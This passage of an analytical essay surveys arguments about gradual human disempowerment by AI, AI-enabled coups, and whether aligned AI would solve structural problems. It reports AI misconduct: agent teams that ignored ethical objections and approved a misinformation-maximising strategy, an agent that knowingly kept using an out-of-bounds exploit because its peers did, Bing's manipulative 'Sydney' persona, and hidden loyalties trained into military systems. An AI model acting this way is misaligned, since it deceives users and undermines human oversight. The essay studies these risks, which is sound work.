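The dismissed workers lose their wages and buy fewer hammers. Without large-scale redistribution, households account for a smaller share of demand, and production shifts towards whoever still has money, such as owners, governments and other automated companies. This may not look alarming in the early years. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise while AI is automating the first tasks and collapse before it has automated the last. The model assumes that the share of tasks left to humans falls to zero within a fixed time,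 so it can't be used to predict whether that will happen. But the result suggests that rising wages would be poor evidence of safety.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Hammer Co.'s government used to get its revenue largely from taxes on people like the hammer makers, so it had a financial interest in their health, schooling and willingness to cooperate. After automation, most of its revenue comes from AI companies' profits.

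The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by resources such as oil and depends less on its citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes or votes, and that states relying on AI to run the economy and the military could end up similar.

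The comparison with oil states may understate the problem, because those states still need human police officers, soldiers and clerks. It may also overstate the problem, because resource income seems to do less damage where strong institutions exist before the money arrives. Norway, for example, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, the state of a country's institutions at the time of automation would matter a great deal.

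Elections could continue while humans lose control. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve, and people may be richer than ever. Politicians still sign the laws, but AI systems draft them, explain them and carry them out, and citizens can no longer follow or influence much of this. In the severe outcome, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

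Governments are under competitive pressure too. If one army lets AI make battlefield decisions, enemies that wait for human officers will be at a disadvantage. A government could therefore escape its citizens' control by automating its forces, even if it never meant to.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

Relying on the state to correct an automated economy can weaken voters' ability to correct the state. Suppose the government taxes the automated companies and pays every citizen a generous income. Everyone has enough to eat, but citizens now live on payments from a government that does not need their taxes, which gives it more leverage over them and leaves them with less over it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since it turns an economic problem into greater dependence on the state.

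Companies can also influence the governments and voters that are supposed to constrain them. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Automated companies would have more money, better tools of persuasion, and an equally clear interest in fewer restrictions. Voters who might resist would be getting much of their news, advice and even companionship from AI systems.

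The paper gives a small example of culture spreading partly through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, would adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but the persona survived partly because machines reproduced it easily.

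Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment could be permanent and could plausibly end in extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. It is hard to deny their claims that being needed gives people leverage and that competition encourages automation. It is far less clear that competition would force people to give up final control as well as daily decisions, or that these losses would add up to a permanent one. For these later steps, the paper offers mechanisms and historical parallels, but doesn't estimate how strong any of the feedback is. It makes a good case that disempowerment could happen this way, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

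### Critch's processes without a culprit

Andrew Critch had described much of the economic part four years earlier. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated companies gradually stop serving people. Critch told the story several times with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, the banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or fall behind. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

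Every version of the scenario ends with human extinction. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which he says acts as a control loop, like a thermostat that returns a room to the same temperature whichever window someone opens. If one company or profession holds out, the pressure leads to the same outcome by another route.

He also applied the idea to war. In his example, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to respond with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. Putting people in charge of the launch changes little if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A more reliable detector would reduce the danger, but so would ending both countries' reliance on threats of annihilation.

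Critch wrote all the versions himself, so their similar endings are not evidence that real events would end the same way. The versions do clarify the claim. If it is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would barely change the result, but changing the terms of competition would change it. This kind of process can also be beneficial. Critch endorsed a proposal for regulators to compete in a market for ways of reducing AI risks, which would make competition a source of protection.

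Kulveit and colleagues explain why states and cultures might fail to stop such an economy, a failure Critch mostly assumed. Critch's story also left unclear whether the AI systems were obedient. In the 2025 argument, the drift can occur even while every system correctly follows the goals it received.

### When rulers no longer need people to obey

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, police who will make arrests and officials who will process the paperwork, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The possibility of refusal also restrains rulers in quieter times, because a government that badly mistreats the people it recruits its army from risks being disobeyed.

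Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could weaken this restraint. Automated forces would replace people who can question orders, and mass surveillance could let a government detect and break up unrest before it becomes a threat. They also note that AI systems under effective control do not build rival power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of personal conviction. An aspiring dictator would want all three traits, and an honest government would also find the first two very useful.

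In the argument about AI-enabled coups, someone deliberately causes the weakening that otherwise happens gradually. A coup normally requires many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. If AI can do their jobs, a much smaller group might be enough. A head of state could commission military systems that take orders from no one else. Engineers at an AI company, or a foreign intelligence service, could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later buys in good faith. Or the leaders of a company could keep a far stronger model for themselves and use it for hacking, strategy and propaganda.

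A coup leader could not rely on an army of machines that might misinterpret orders or follow goals of their own. A successful AI-enabled coup would therefore be fairly good evidence that someone had solved intent alignment, at least for the person in charge.

A system trained to refuse unlawful orders would offer some protection by restoring part of the check on rulers that human soldiers used to provide. Somebody would still have to decide which orders are unlawful and stop the ruler from retraining the system. Alignment researchers can supply the training method, but deciding who may change the system and who oversees those changes is a constitutional problem.

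Power concentration and takeover by misaligned AI are also linked. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it with weapons and administration, and cannot easily ask the officials they have shut out to supervise it. If the systems are secretly misaligned, the coup has removed the people best placed to stop them. Preventing coups could therefore also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

No one has yet carried out such a coup, and much of the argument depends on how far armed forces automate, since a few loyal drones cannot run a country. As long as an army is mostly people, soldiers can refuse orders, and the public can see a ruler trying to replace them with machines. But a loyalty hidden in those machines might go unnoticed until someone used it.

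### Do well-behaved systems make well-behaved groups?

Gradual disempowerment and coups are forecasts, but researchers can already test something narrower, whether a group of AI systems behaves as well as its members do alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles, all running the same model.

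Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting assignments based on large enforcement actions by American federal agencies. In one, the client wanted to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done by making discriminatory loans. The other two tasks involved writing software. One was a news recommender that had to maximise views, using a dataset in which false stories got more views. The other was a hospital program that had to keep costs down without missing patients with sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

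Another model graded each consulting proposal for business value and, separately, for ethics, using criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on average than single agents on business goals, but 2.92 points lower on ethics (on a scale from 1 to 7). Part of the ethics gap came from single agents refusing the job, which earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

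Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had produced them. They gave the teams 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, and their scores correlated only moderately with the model's (0.57), but both sets of scores showed the same gap.

The transcripts suggest that it arises in ways familiar from large organisations. A manager agent splits the task, and an agent that only has to prepare a financial projection does not consider whether the whole plan is legal. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email. Colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to those agents, so the objections never reached the final proposal. In one of the software runs, an agent designed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had itself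 built a more balanced method but approved the plan without comment.

When Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, teams scored almost as well as single agents on ethics in two settings, but the gap in the third did not change. The table shows how far teams fell below single agents, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
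|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

In the news task, single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount with the newer model, so the teams remained just as far behind. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did, while two GPT models mostly showed none. The lack of a gap was not always a good sign, since GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in teams, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

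In two of the three settings, a better model nearly closed the gap without anyone having to redesign the organisation. That is a fair argument for putting alignment first, while the third setting is an argument for structural work. I would not put much weight on either, because the experiment covered so few settings and only two model generations, but it does show that testing a model alone can be misleading.

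"Less aligned" here means that the teams departed from the developer's rules while giving clients the profitable plans they asked for. So the experiment is weak evidence that AI groups stop obeying their users, and better evidence that dividing up work can remove a restraint that the developer trained into each agent. Something similar happens when a bureaucracy carries out a policy that few of its members would have carried out alone.

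Großmann (2026) discusses this result alongside three others in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Giordano De Marzo and colleagues defined an agent as aligned if it kept its default opinion, and found that pressure to conform could push a whole population to the opposite opinion. Mason Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common goal and a private channel. Even without being told to collude, the agents could end up pursuing conflicting goals and lowering the group's performance, although they did not always act on their talk of collusion. Tanav Singh Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially altered the group's decisions.

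Großmann concludes that alignment does not compose, meaning that a guarantee about each part does not carry over to the whole. Developers would have to establish alignment again for the group, and again once the group interacts with companies, laws and markets. But as Großmann acknowledges, the four studies define alignment differently, and none shows that its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. A defender of alignment-first research can reply that the groups were flawed because their agents were. The same reply applies to the Hugging Face attack. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the exploit as out of bounds and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Its peers' behaviour seems to have mattered, but a properly aligned agent would have stopped.

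The general claim doesn't depend on these experiments. The example of the two hammer companies already shows that agents perfectly loyal to different owners can produce a result that both owners dislike. Making agents more loyal doesn't remove conflicts between the people they serve. The members of Shen's teams, by contrast, shared a goal, and their failures look like problems of management and training, which better models may overcome.

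Großmann's examples are not limited to groups of agents. When a crime-prediction program sends more police to a district, they observe more crime there, and the program then sends even more police. Researchers have shown that this loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The program does what its users asked. Still, bad policing is recoverable, and so are most of the harms on Großmann's list. Großmann replies that catastrophic risks in a complex society are hard to identify in advance. That is true and a good reason to monitor AI's effects now, but it does not show that such harms grow into a permanent loss of control.

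### Would people let it happen?

Disempowerment on this scale would hurt a great many people, and they might fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his reading, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and changing beliefs about AI.

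Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals whom it has left without work or autonomy. Such a conflict has precedents in England, where textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Fear of advanced AI could even redirect its development before the feared systems exist, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička calls a disruption of this kind a social singularity.

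Jedlička also objects that the 2025 argument assumes AI will spread roughly evenly around the world. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over companies and public debate. He expects AI to spread at different speeds, with different political results.

These are good objections to the prediction of a smooth, worldwide decline, but they are weaker against the danger of losing control. Kulveit and colleagues argued that when institutions correct one another, the corrections can backfire, and that automated security forces could make revolt hopeless. Differences between countries protect people only if the cautious countries can stay cautious, and in Critch's story of the banks, the countries with strict rules are the ones that give way.

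The disagreement is largely about timing. Mass resistance may succeed while soldiers and police are still human, as past movements sometimes have. Once AI has replaced them, we can learn little from precedents such as the Luddites, because every earlier government needed people to put down a rebellion. Many people would probably object only after losing their jobs, and nobody knows whether that will happen before or after the security forces automate. Researchers could at least start tracking this.

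Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves may be partly luck. His critique therefore mainly adds violent and unpredictable possibilities to the gradual scenario. Some of them lead away from disempowerment, while others could give a frightened government a reason to automate its police.

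### Who would hold the power in the end?

Another objection accepts that these pressures exist but doubts that they would lead to humans losing control. Some readers of the 2025 paper asked for one concrete story, even a caricature, in which shareholders, voters and rulers all lose power. If AI runs Hammer Co. faithfully, the owners collect the profits. They may not understand how the company works, but plenty of shareholders today receive dividends from companies they don't understand. If people were going hungry while the economy served machines, a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. And if a ruler abolished elections, at least one human would still be in control.

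A similar objection to Critch's story is that a company aligned with its owners would also automate fully and trade with the other automated companies, so it is unclear when it would start spending its resources against its owners' wishes.

People at the top may have less freedom than they seem to. Companies whose owners spend the profits grow more slowly than those whose owners reinvest everything. A ruler who diverts resources to the population, or insists on understanding each decision, may fall behind a rival state. Owners and rulers keep their titles, but only by doing what they must to compete. Chief executives and prime ministers already face a mild version of this, since they often serve their institutions as much as they direct them.

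Whether this leads to complete disempowerment depends on whether human control has a one-off or a recurring cost. Imagine two equally rich groups, only one of which insists on keeping people in charge. If this costs the group a tenth of its resources once, it will have 90 percent as much as its rival from then on, a loss but not a catastrophe. If it costs a tenth every year, relative to the rival, the group will have about 12 percent as much after 20 years and about 0.5 percent after 50. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires something like the recurring cost, which they have not shown to exist. People might pay most of the cost early, by building systems that represent their interests well, and then compete on nearly equal terms.

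The request for a concrete story therefore remains largely unanswered. On present evidence, the mechanism seems more likely to produce extreme inequality, or rule by a few people, than a world where every human loses control. If a few owners or one government controlled everything, that would still be a catastrophe for nearly everyone else, and intent alignment would not have prevented it. If the most likely outcome is rule by a small group, structural research on who controls powerful AI, and on keeping soldiers and officials able to refuse orders, deserves more effort than attempts to hold off a fully automated economy that no human wants.

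## Whether aligned AI would solve the structural problems itself

The owner of Hammer Co. automated step by step without asking where it would lead, but an owner with an honest and very capable AI system could ask it. If the system forecast that humans would lose control of the company within ten years, the owner would presumably try to prevent it, and so would competitors, shareholders and the head of state. People who would leave structural problems to aligned AI think such advice would be enough to keep humans in control. Their opponents disagree.

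The two sides have debated this mainly in two online discussions. The first, in 2021, was about Critch's story of automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The second, in 2025, was about the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

### People losing power would want to know

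Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the optimistic case in 2025. If developers could make an AI system do what a particular person wants, with little added cost or delay, he doubts that humans as a whole would lose control.

Greenblatt expects the people who run companies and states to ask their AI systems where different ways of organising things would lead, and to choose something else if the forecast is that the humans in charge will end up powerless. He also expects them to want any AI that runs the organisation to be honest with them and to follow their instructions rather than some abstract mission, because letting it pursue the mission would mean giving up their own power. He grants that humanity would be in trouble if people did align every AI to something like a charity's mission, but he thinks people with power are too savvy to do that. If a few organisations escape human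 control anyway, he expects everyone else's advisers to notice, and the courts can step in. Even if the courts fail, the runaway organisations hold only part of the world's resources.

None of this requires altruism or a treaty, since a shareholder votes against a dangerous structure to avoid losing power. Greenblatt expects that some people may deceive others, or deny them honest advisers, to gain power. But his argument requires only that some powerful people ask for advice before their own organisations have deluded them, and he finds it hard to believe that none would.

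He concedes that some humans might seize far more power than they have now, that poor coordination could spread biological weapons, and that almost everyone might lose their job. He also considers it plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts during the transition, even without any misalignment. He said that the typical person should not find his position reassuring. But he disputes the stronger claim that no human would remain in control.

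*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic reply to the 2025 paper, similarly argues that the paper's paths to disempowerment still rely on misaligned AI. Its author values the paper's account of competitive pressure but finds these paths much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. If these critics are right, aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment but leave several other structural problems, including power concentration.

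### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's argument builds on an older one. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagined a world where unaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control 99 percent. One might hope that humans would then get at least 99 percent of the future. Christiano took the reasoning from fellow alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. It divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, by symmetry each ends up with the same share as the AI.

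The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, a group of humans with equal resources can have its own aligned AI do the same. The name comes from game theory, where mathematicians show that a player in some games cannot be at a disadvantage by arguing that the player could always adopt the opponent's strategy.

Christiano argues that people with complicated wishes could compete with an AI whose only goal is growth, because they can postpone pursuing those wishes. Their own AI can first gather what he calls flexible influence, meaning money, knowledge and security that they can later use for whatever they decide they want. Until then it saves, invests and defends itself just as the other AI does, and the two differ only in how they finally use what they have gained.

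Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail. If alignment is unsolved, people have no loyal system to copy the strategy for them. People also care about things besides their influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1 percent of all resources invests everything and humans invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI has 1 unit against 9.9 and might end up with about 9 percent of the future instead of 1 percent. An AI without other concerns might also be more ruthless. Christiano treated this as a one-time loss that a human majority might partly recover by taxing savers. In the discussion under the essay, he worried more that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

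Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected that two of Christiano's aims conflict. An AI that respects its user's wishes must also respect the user's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against a rival AI that has no user. Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "make me money and make sure I stay in control of it", which leave the planning to the system, rather than "start a car company". That answers the objection for people willing to give such broad instructions. But the broader the instruction, the less the user can check how the system carries it out, and the more the user relies on alignment having been solved.

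The assumption also does not cover how influence is shared among humans. If ten people own nearly everything at the start and all copy the best strategy, they will still own nearly everything at the end.

### Christiano's reply to Critch

Christiano applied the same reasoning to Critch's automated companies. He and others asked at what point a company loyal to its shareholders would start to act against them.

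Critch had argued that competition rewards companies that produce and reinvest as much as possible. Christiano agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A company that will one day pay for its owners' retirement can reinvest just as much today as one that will never pay anyone. He thought that eventually serving human values would sacrifice very little efficiency, even over cosmological time. He also pressed Critch to describe a particular decision. He asked why a loyal AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading, and why, if food and oxygen were running short, it would not work as hard to secure them as it worked to build factories.

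Critch answered that the board itself would end the conversation. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but nobody coordinates them to stop.

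Critch also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. Even if a system is 99.99 percent aligned, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them.

Christiano was not persuaded. He wrote that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a paradigm example of misalignment. On his view, an AI is misaligned if it takes your property and returns it only when you check in every day.

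This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Under Christiano's own 2018 definition, a chief executive that gives a fair warning and then follows an explicit order looks aligned. But he makes a good point that the board wanted speed because it wanted profits it could use. A system that understood this would make it easy for the board to get the money back and change course. Much therefore depends on how much work it takes for the board to stay in charge. If an AI can condense a year of business into a page and pay out on request, few boards would give up control to go slightly faster. Critch's story becomes much more plausible if real oversight takes weeks of expert work each month.

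### Ten firms in a race none of them wants

Critch's boards all see the problem and continue anyway. A hypothetical example shows when that can happen. Ten firms let AI run their business while human staff review the important decisions. The review is slow, and each firm is free to drop it. Each owner has a loyal adviser whose forecasts are always right.

In the first case, which is the one Greenblatt has in mind, the harm from dropping review falls on the firm that drops it. The firm gains 3 from speed, but its owner is likely to lose control of the company, a loss of 5 to the owner. Without an adviser, the owner guesses that the loss is 1 and drops review. The adviser corrects the guess, so the owner keeps review, and no firm has to talk to any other.

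Now suppose the harm spreads to all ten firms. The table shows how much one firm gains or loses in two races, compared with a world where everyone keeps review.

| What the firms do | Race driven by fear | Race driven by temptation |
|---|---|---|
| All ten keep review | 0 | 0 |
| All ten drop it | −7 | −7 |
| This firm keeps it, nine drop it | −9 | −9 |
| This firm drops it, nine keep it | −1 | +2 |

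The races differ in one number. In the race driven by fear, no firm gains by being the first to drop review. A firm drops it only because it expects the others to, in which case dropping it means losing 7 instead of 9. Honest advisers can end this race if they can convince each other. Once a firm has good reason to believe that the other nine will keep review, its own best choice is to keep it too, so no enforcement is needed.

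The race driven by temptation is the hammer makers' prisoner's dilemma with ten players. A firm that drops review gains 3 but lowers the payoff of all ten firms, including its own, by 1, so it ends up 2 better off whatever the others do. All ten therefore drop review, and each loses 7. The advisers forecast this perfectly, but each also truthfully tells its owner that the firm would do even worse if it alone kept review.

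A binding agreement changes the advice. If a contract takes effect only when all ten firms sign, each firm loses 7 by refusing and nothing by signing, so every adviser recommends signing. The firms still need enforcement, because each could gain 2 by cheating after it signs. With a fine of 10, inspectors have to catch more than one cheat in five to deter cheating. The agreement is worth having as long as each firm spends less than 7 on negotiation and inspection.

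David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, thinks the main uncertainty is how hard it will be to coordinate. He told Greenblatt that things might be fine if coordination is easy, but that if it is hard, people might foresee the harm and still fail to prevent it.

Aligned AI should make agreements easier to reach and verify. It could draft the contract, find terms that all ten firms accept and carry out the inspections. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, went further in the discussion of Critch's post, suggesting that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to their first aligned systems, even if those systems were bad at cooperating. Such systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She thought it plausible that this reduces the problem of cooperation to the problem of alignment, but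 she wanted more research on it.

Duvenaud does not know whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make a threat they cannot take back. The less sophisticated states might also refuse any complicated power-sharing deal for fear of a hidden trick.

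*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares an honest AI adviser to the UN's climate panel, whose detailed warnings have not got governments to do enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and catastrophic risk, had argued in 2021 that nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because a handful of powers would have to agree and their advisers would be warning leaders of their own imminent deaths. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly two fifths of the world economy, enough to force smaller players to comply. He granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

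Shulman's comparison fits a forecast of extinction, but it fits a slow loss of influence much less well, because that harm comes later and falls first on people who are not making the decisions. A president who hears that everyone will die has a strong reason to negotiate, but may not mind hearing that voters will matter a little less each year.

The ten-firm example also leaves humans with most of their resources. If each firm starts with 100 and loses 7, its human owner still has 93, and no machine has taken the rest. Greenblatt argued more generally that human dysfunction mostly wastes resources or moves them between people. He accepted that a race could in principle leave every human with almost nothing, but he saw no plausible account of how it would. Without such an account, failing to coordinate is a serious harm but doesn't amount to humans losing control.

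An agreement among the owners would not necessarily help anyone else, either. Their advisers count only costs to the owners, so ten firms could agree on terms that harm their neighbours. Governments have reason to be suspicious of such agreements, and Critch cited antitrust law as an obstacle to the ones he wanted. Somebody has to decide which agreements between competitors the law should allow, and an adviser loyal to one competitor is poorly placed to do it.

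### Loyal to whom?

Greenblatt's argument depends on people recognising their own interests and being able to act on them. Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, thinks this overstates how much control powerful individuals have today. A party leader or chief executive gets status and money from an institution and serves it in return. According to Kulveit, most of this happens unconsciously. The party leader sincerely believes that what is good for the party is also right, and so may never ask an adviser whether the two conflict.

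Kulveit was responding to Greenblatt's prediction that shareholders, board members and officials would be very interested in whether a change would take away their power. The prediction seems right for a founder who controls most of the votes, but less convincing for a minister who can quickly be replaced by someone more willing to accept the change.

Kulveit's other objection is that companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. He doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align current systems to individual people. In his example, a citizen asks an AI whether humans are losing control. The AI says that they are and that the government needs massive reform. It offers some mental health advice instead of help with reform, explaining that the law forbids such help and that overseers loyal to the government are watching.

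Even if everyone had a loyal AI, organisations would have them too. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) gives an example in which people hold 60 percent of the agency in the world, companies 20 percent and states 20 percent. A company's AI systems share one goal and can pool everything they know, while those of a million citizens serve different people and have to negotiate. Each citizen could therefore become far more capable and still lose ground to the company. The percentages are illustrative, but organisations do coordinate more easily than individuals, and unions and political parties exist partly to make up for that.

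Greenblatt expects companies to stay under human control because they have human owners. But as another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out, a company that faithfully raises its share price can still harm its shareholders. It may pollute their town, exploit them as customers, or ruin a competitor whose shares they own. An adviser could explain all this to a small shareholder, but would still have to add that one vote will not change anything. This is the same problem as in the earlier race driven by temptation, with millions of players instead of ten.

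Kulveit's argument is therefore more convincing about ordinary citizens and small shareholders, and Greenblatt's about the few people who can give an organisation orders. Both could be right about those groups, in which case power would become concentrated in the few who give the orders.

### Competitors that do not stop to ask

One of Greenblatt's critics argued that asking for advice would be too slow. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, the critic said, an organisation that spends hours or weeks letting humans reach an informed decision will destroy itself. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said he expected investors to ask why they should fund human staff when a fully automated company would be more competitive.

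Greenblatt replied that he had never proposed human approval for every decision. He argued that people can let AI run a company as long as humans decide how to spend the profits. They only need to ask occasionally where things are heading, or have a system that watches over their interests without being asked.

The critic then offered a simple thought experiment. Groups A and B compete for a week, and only the more powerful group survives. The humans in A ask their AI for as much power as possible. The humans in B ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would win and that its humans would no longer be in control.

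Greenblatt did not see why only one group should survive, but he worked through a similar case to show how much depends on alignment. In it, two AI companies are racing, and B wants its humans to keep control while A does not care. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's and let B's humans decide how that power is finally used, so B wins almost half the time. If alignment is unsolved, B might spend a month on safety, with a 50 percent chance of success. B then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, a 2/6 chance. The chance that B wins and its humans stay in control is half of that, or 1/6.

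Unsolved alignment caused the delay that cut B's chances by two-thirds. In this model, the argument from speed supports making alignment easier, but it gives little reason to think that structural problems would remain once alignment is easy.

A harder version of the objection is that the owner of a perfectly aligned system may not know it is aligned. The critic expects good evidence of alignment to remain expensive, and companies that skip the checks will move faster. A loyal AI might also tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner facing bankruptcy might well accept that risk. After ten such gambles, the chance that the latest system is still aligned is about 35 percent.

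In this story the first AI is loyal and honest throughout, and the owner understands the risk. Greenblatt could fairly call the result ordinary misalignment, but solving alignment for the first AI did not prevent it. Cheaper ways to test a successor would help, and developing them is mostly technical work. An enforceable agreement not to deploy untested successors would also help, and that is mostly structural work.

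### What a loyal adviser does with foolish wishes

Steven Byrnes was unsure whether aligned AI would make people's decisions wiser. His optimistic side agreed with Christiano that people do not want disasters, so when an AI forecasts one, they will ask what they can do about it, and the AI will tell them. His pessimistic side proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people cannot create new wisdom from nothing.

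Byrnes explained the pessimistic side by pointing out that a person's own preferences can conflict. Someone may want to live a long life but not want to cause trouble, question a cherished belief, or think too hard about an unpleasant subject. No adviser can satisfy all of these wishes. If an AI respects the wish not to hear bad news, its user may end up miserable or dead, and Byrnes would still call the AI aligned. He thought Christiano was wrong to treat a terrible outcome as proof that the AI had failed to do what its user wanted.

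Developers could train the AI to give more weight to wishes people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thought this might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, who would have to be wise enough to want such a system. Customers would also have to choose it over one that flatters them. The system would be designed to change people's minds, which fits badly with the idea that humans stay in control and makes it important to get the design right the first time.

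Kulveit had similar worries and added that an AI that works out the implications of someone's contradictory values could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He also noticed that existing systems already do a lot of this, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

Another participant answered Byrnes with the strategy-stealing argument. People who ignore good advice will lose influence to people who take it. If only 1 percent of humanity takes it, the part of humanity that controls the future shrinks a hundredfold, but this happens only once, and humans remain in control. That 1 percent might even help the rest catch up.

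Byrnes replied that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone cooperates. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate an end to a race and the other half think this is stupid, the race continues. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, rules in the United States hindered testing. If half the officials had asked an AI how to lift those rules, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing might well have remained illegal. This point seems the most important part of his argument, because a minority that takes good advice can protect its own wealth but cannot keep a treaty for everyone else.

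### Advisers that are bad at institutions

All these arguments assume that the adviser is competent. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system may try to help and still give poor advice. One participant, trying to reconstruct Kulveit's view, suggested that companies will build the abilities that sell, which may not include designing institutions. That skill is also hard to train, because nobody finds out for decades whether a new constitution keeps a government answerable to its citizens, whereas a mathematician can check a proof soon after a model writes it.

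In the 2021 discussion, one participant imagined two governments that let AI systems make military commitments because the systems had performed well at other things. The systems sincerely recommended hair-trigger threats, which led to a war that nobody could stop. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand so much authority to such incompetent systems. He argued that an AI good enough to earn that trust should be able to forecast a catastrophe. His critic doubted that leaders would judge the systems' competence so well, and suggested that if they did, it might be because researchers had already built good ways to test how AI systems handle conflict.

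People who favour deferral argue that if a superhuman AI cannot solve these problems, human researchers certainly can't, and should work on something else. But researchers can do useful work without solving the problems. Before anyone has to rely on an AI's political advice, they can collect evidence about which agreements have held, or build tests that show whether the advice is any good. The argument also depends on capable AI advisers arriving before the important decisions are made.

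### The assumptions that divide the two sides

Someone who agrees with Greenblatt is likely to believe that once alignment is solved, people can stay in charge with little sacrifice, and that owners and rulers will have systems loyal to them personally and be able to tell whether those systems are loyal. Someone who agrees with Kulveit and Duvenaud is likely to expect that staying in charge will repeatedly require sacrifices that competitors can avoid, and that AI systems will serve organisations. The two sides also disagree about whether smarter advisers make agreements easier or just make the bargaining more elaborate. Duvenaud calls this last question empirical, and researchers could begin to study it by giving AI negotiators the temptation race and steadily improving the models.

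Greenblatt and many of his opponents also measure success differently. Greenblatt's argument succeeds if some humans remain in control, while many of his opponents want to protect the influence of nearly everyone. He largely agrees with them that this broader influence is in danger. Duvenaud accepts that systems aligned to one person or organisation will at some point start working on the problem for them.

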